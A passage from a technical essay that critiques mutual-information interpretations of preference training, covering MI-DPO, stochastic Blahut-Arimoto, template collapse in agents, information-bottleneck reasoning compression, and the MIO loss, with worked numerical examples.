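Every prior in the table depends on the prompt. The derivation of the loss still works, because it treats one prompt at a time, but the loss is no longer linked to mutual information. As with the RLHF reference policy, a prior that depends on the whole prompt leaves no mutual information to penalise. DPO penalises distance from the reference model, and the match with MI-DPO does not give any of the eight methods an information-theoretic meaning.

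Five of the priors also contain the policy, but the derivation of the exponential formula holds the prior fixed while the policy varies, so for those five only the two loss formulas match.

Matching a formula is also a very easy test to pass. For any score f(x,y), if we set the prior q(y) proportional to π(y|x) exp(−βf(x,y)), the log-ratio (1/β) log [π(y|x)/q(y)] equals f(x,y) plus a constant that cancels in the loss. Any loss of the form −log σ(f(x,y_w) − f(x,y_l)) is therefore a "special case" of MI-DPO, whatever its score measures. Tutunov and colleagues note that methods with additional constraints, such as CPO and ORPO, don't fit without an extension.

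### Does optimising the prior help?

Tutunov and colleagues also propose minimising the loss over the policy and the prior together. They point out that the resulting loss can't be higher than the minimum for any fixed prior. This is true of any function of two variables, and here a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better policy.

Moving prior probability from winners to losers can bring the DPO loss close to zero without changing the policy, provided no response in the dataset is both a winner and a loser. This condition is likely to hold for long responses, since each usually appears with only one prompt. The shift raises each winner's ratio π/q and lowers each loser's, so the prior memorises the preferences instead of the policy learning them. At β = 10, a policy equal to the reference starts with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per pair. A prior that makes each loser e^46 times as probable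 as its winner, relative to the policy's own odds, reduces the loss to 0.01. This 46-nat change is modest for responses of several hundred tokens, whose log-probabilities can be hundreds of nats in magnitude.

Limiting the possible priors, as Tutunov and colleagues do in general terms, would stop the loss from reaching zero but would leave the same incentive in place. The capitals example happens to be protected, because "Nairobi" beats "Paris" for Kenya and loses to it for France, and no prompt-independent prior can satisfy both pairs.

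The objective suggests a better way to update the prior q, which is to fit it to the policy's responses without their prompts. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data cover enough pairs, DPO training with q fixed leads to the exponential solution, which is the first half of a Blahut-Arimoto iteration. Fitting q to the resulting responses is the second half. Alternating the two steps would give a preference-training method that penalises the mutual information between prompt and response.

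Tutunov and colleagues report no experiments. They describe the paper as work in progress and list an empirical comparison as the next step.

### Stochastic Blahut-Arimoto

Pedro Ortega, who derived the exponential formula with Braun, sketches a different route in *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*. It needs a language model to act as the prior over texts and a reward for each text. The first version has no prompt. It could sample directly from the optimal policy with the acceptance test that Genewein and colleagues used to represent search time, but at a large β that test rejects almost everything. The method therefore takes small steps:

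1. Draw texts from the current model and accept them using a small inverse temperature α in place of β.
2. Stop if all the accepted texts would also pass the test at the target β.
3. Otherwise, fine-tune the model on the accepted texts and return to step 1.

If fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of the accepted texts, each round has the same effect as a reference reset in RLHF, and the model reaches the optimal policy for β after β/α rounds.

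The stopping rule generally overshoots that point. For example, suppose training uses only the question about Kenya, with a uniform starting model, a target β of 5, steps of 0.5 and 100 accepted texts per round. The optimal policy at β = 5 gives the generic answer 12% of the time, and the test at β = 5 rejects most generic answers. The chance that all 100 texts pass is tiny, so training continues until the inverse temperature is roughly 10. Stopping after β/α rounds would be more accurate.

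Without a prompt, there is also no mutual information to limit. The policy is its own marginal, so further rounds would just concentrate it on the texts with the highest reward. Ortega recognises that users supply prompts, and that training on accepted texts as above would bias the model, since the reward doesn't affect which prompts arrive. He proposes a "memory-constrained" agent to solve this, but the note ends with an unfinished objective, expected reward minus (1/β) I( ), whose brackets are still empty.

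The natural way to apply this to language models would be to draw candidate responses from a model that doesn't see the prompt and accept those that suit the prompt. Search time would then be a serious obstacle. Under Genewein and colleagues' bound, the average number of draws per accepted response is at least the exponential of the rate. If a policy's responses identify which of 50,000 equally likely prompts they answer, each accepted response would take at least 50,000 draws on average.

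### Which information should a model discard?

MI-DPO and Ortega's note both assume that responses should carry less information about prompts. Recent papers on language models seem to disagree about this, but they measure information between different pairs of variables, and some of them use a different training objective. Wang and colleagues treat low mutual information as a fault. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, and Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, set out to reduce mutual information. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, presents RLHF and DPO as ways of maximising it.

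| Work | Information between | Stated aim | What training uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutunov and colleagues | Prompt and response | Reduce | Preference loss with a chosen prior |
| Wang and colleagues | Everything the agent sees before a turn, and its reasoning in that turn | Keep high | Ordinary rewards on selected prompts |
| Massoli and colleagues | Question and reasoning | Reduce | Penalty on description length |
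| Lei and colleagues | Question and reasoning | Reduce | Entropy weighted by each token's usefulness |
| *The Hidden Link* | Trained model and a model of preferred responses | Increase | A modified preference loss |

### Reasoning that ignores the input

Wang and colleagues found a failure in language-model agents that they call "template collapse", in which the reasoning stays varied and fluent but comes to barely depend on the input. Developers often monitor training through the entropy of the reasoning for a given input, H(Z|X), which stays high during template collapse. The policy that names a random city regardless of the question is a simple example.

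In their training runs, the estimate of mutual information fell before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, their best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information is therefore the more useful warning sign, though a correlation of 0.39 is modest.

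Their explanation is that an agent learns from differences in reward when it attempts the same prompt several times. If all the attempts score about the same, the learning signal is weak, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus affect the model as strongly as before. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance, they found that the gradient from the task grew with the variance, while the gradient from the regularisers stayed flat.

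They also trained separate models on each quarter of the prompts, ranked by variance, in Sokoban. Success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the decline monotonic, which is slightly wrong for success but right for the information estimate, which fell from 0.95 to 0.73. (These estimates are rescaled and are not in nats.)

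They call both regularisers "input-agnostic", which fits the entropy bonus better than the KL penalty. The reference policy sees the prompt, so a KL gradient of constant size can still point in a different direction for each prompt, and a stronger KL penalty should help preserve whatever dependence on the input the starting model had. In their comparison, changing the strength of the KL penalty changed entropy more than it changed the information estimate.

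Their remedy is to update only on the prompts with the most reward variance. In one Sokoban comparison, this kept about three of every eight prompts and raised success from 12.9% to 23.6% and the information estimate from 0.83 to 1.80. Averaged over four tasks, the best success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model rose by 6.9 points. But in one setting on the navigation task FrozenLake, filtering lowered success by 5 points. The prompts there had similar reward variance, so the filter discarded data more or less at random.

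One result counts against using mutual information as a target in its own right. When Wang and colleagues kept every prompt but discarded half of the attempts, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while their information estimate, a proxy for how much responses depend on the input, fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

Template collapse resembles what an information penalty does to a policy when rewards differ too little, as in the capitals example, where the policy gives a generic answer. But no one had applied such a penalty to these agents. The experiments suggest that adding one would be risky where rewards barely distinguish good reasoning from bad.

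### Penalties on reasoning traces

Massoli and colleagues want models to reason more briefly. They start from the information bottleneck, the principle of compressing a variable while keeping its information about a target. Their objective rewards reasoning Z that helps to predict the correct answer Y given the question X, and penalises I(X;Z). To bound I(X;Z), they use a frozen language model as the prior over reasoning. This prior is conditioned on the earlier reasoning tokens but not on the question, so the KL penalty for diverging from it would be an upper bound on the mutual information.

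The reward they actually train on leaves part of that bound out. It subtracts only the description length of the reasoning, −log q(z), which averages to

I(X;Z) + H(Z|X) + KL(m‖q),

where m is now the overall distribution of the reasoning. The middle term penalises variety in the reasoning for a single question, which an information penalty does not. Massoli and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus can supply the missing term, but it would need the same weight as the penalty to cancel H(Z|X). Without it, the objective is linear in the policy, so some deterministic policy is always optimal and the exponential solution no longer applies.

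Mutual information can account for only a tiny part of this penalty. Suppose a 5,000-token trace averages 0.5 nats per token under the prior, for a description length of 2,500 nats. With 50,000 training questions, I(X;Z) is at most ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats. At the milder of the two penalty weights, 0.00005 per nat, the whole penalty is 0.125, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Mutual information accounts for at most about 0.0005 of that penalty.

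The method works well for shortening reasoning. On five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model DeepScaleR went from 44.8% accuracy with 6,747 tokens per answer to 46.3% with 5,101. A larger prior cut answers to 3,370 tokens, half the original length, with almost no change in accuracy (44.7%). Many of the individual gains are within the margin of error, but accuracy rose in 25 of 32 comparisons at the milder setting.

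Massoli and colleagues also show that an ordinary length penalty is the special case of a uniform prior, where every token has the same description length. Comparing the two priors therefore directly tests whether the language-model prior matters. At nearly equal average lengths, DeepScaleR averaged 49.9% with the language-model prior and 46.0% with the uniform one. These averages replace one of the mathematics benchmarks with GPQA, a science test on which the gap was widest. The model trained with the language-model prior also used fewer phrases that signal redundant reasoning, at 7.5 per thousand tokens compared with 12.2 for the most accurate uniform-prior model.

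These gains don't conflict with the findings on template collapse, because cutting a third round of checking shortens the reasoning without making it less specific to the question. Wang and colleagues also saw reasoning get shorter as templates took over, so we can't tell useful compression from collapse by length alone. Scoring Massoli and colleagues' traces under other questions, as in the batch estimators, would help show which had happened.

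Lei and colleagues start from a similar objective. They minimise the mutual information between the question and the reasoning, minus a multiple of the mutual information between the reasoning and the correct answer. To make this practical, they assume that the overall distribution of reasoning stays fixed during training. Under that assumption, reducing the information between question and reasoning means making the reasoning for each question more random. The assumption is doubtful, because reinforcement learning often changes how long a model reasons and in what style.

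A bigger problem is that their training rule, though it may be sensible, does not follow from the information objective. The derived loss compares the entropy of each token given the question with its entropy given both the question and the correct answer. The model generates its reasoning without access to the correct answer, so these two entropies are equal. With the weight of 2 that Lei and colleagues analyse, the loss reduces to plain token entropy, and minimising it would make the reasoning less random everywhere. They instead weight each token's entropy by its advantage, an estimate of how much better that token is than the alternatives, so training adds randomness at helpful tokens and removes it at unhelpful ones.

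The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics questions. The advantage-weighted term raised the average score on three competition sets from 31.5% to 33.7% with PPO, and from 40.6% to 42.7% with DAPO. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered the same baselines to 29.5% and 38.1%. The three sets contain only 100 problems in total, and each score comes from the best checkpoint. The results offer some support for choosing where to add randomness, but the experiments didn't test whether reasoning should carry less information about the question.

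A prior can also depend on the question. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) uses an information bottleneck to define when partial reasoning already supports the final answer. Its prior for each step depends on the question and a compressed summary of the previous step, so the penalty doesn't count anything that can be predicted from the question alone.

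### Maximising mutual information

*The Hidden Link* derives the DPO loss from the goal of maximising the information between the trained model and a hypothetical model that produces preferred responses, while minimising the information shared with a model of rejected responses. In Tutunov and colleagues' paper, by contrast, the same loss appears as a penalty on mutual information. DPO does not optimise the information between prompt and response in either case.

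Even the mutual information in *The Hidden Link* is hard to define, because it needs two random variables with a joint distribution. If the variables are the two models' responses, and each model answers separately, the responses share no information once the prompt is known. Without conditioning on the prompt, they share at most the information that the trained model's response carries about the prompt. Literally maximising this shared information would tend to favour responses that depend on the prompt, whereas an information penalty discourages that dependence.

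The practical proposal is a new loss called MIO. Let u_w be the winner's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and u_l the same ratio for the loser. The loss is

log(1 + 1/u_w) + ½ log(1 + u_w) + ½ log(1 + u_l).

The first two terms are smallest at u_w = 2, so training stops raising the winner's probability once it is twice that under the reference. The last term keeps pushing the loser's probability down. DPO has no such stopping point, since its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. DPO can also lower the winner's probability along with the loser's, because the two responses often share many tokens. The paper reports that MIO reduces this problem and matches or outperforms existing methods on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. If so, the improvement is probably due to the shape of the loss.

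### Protecting the information that matters

When a user gives an instruction with a question, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the response and the instruction, conditional on the question. If two instructions are equally common and call for different answers, this quantity is ln 2 for a model that always follows the instruction and zero for a model that gives the same answer either way.

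In Dierking and colleagues' tests of cultural values, one-sided training moved models from the first case towards the second, even on topics outside the training data. In most of the failures, the model also could not recognise which answer matched the requested side. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the models' ability to follow instructions and mostly preserved their default side. A model can therefore have a strong default and still follow instructions that override it.

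An information penalty on the whole prompt treats instructions and irrelevant details alike, so only the reward can favour using one over the other. A prior with partial access to the prompt gives a developer more control. Suppose the developer wants factual answers to depend less on the political views a user mentions. If the prior is conditioned on everything in the prompt except those views, and is fitted to the policy's responses, the penalty applies only to what the response reveals about the views given the rest of the prompt. Following an instruction in the rest of the prompt then adds nothing to the penalty. The reward still has to outweigh the penalty when the user's views are relevant, such as when they ask for help writing a speech supporting those views.
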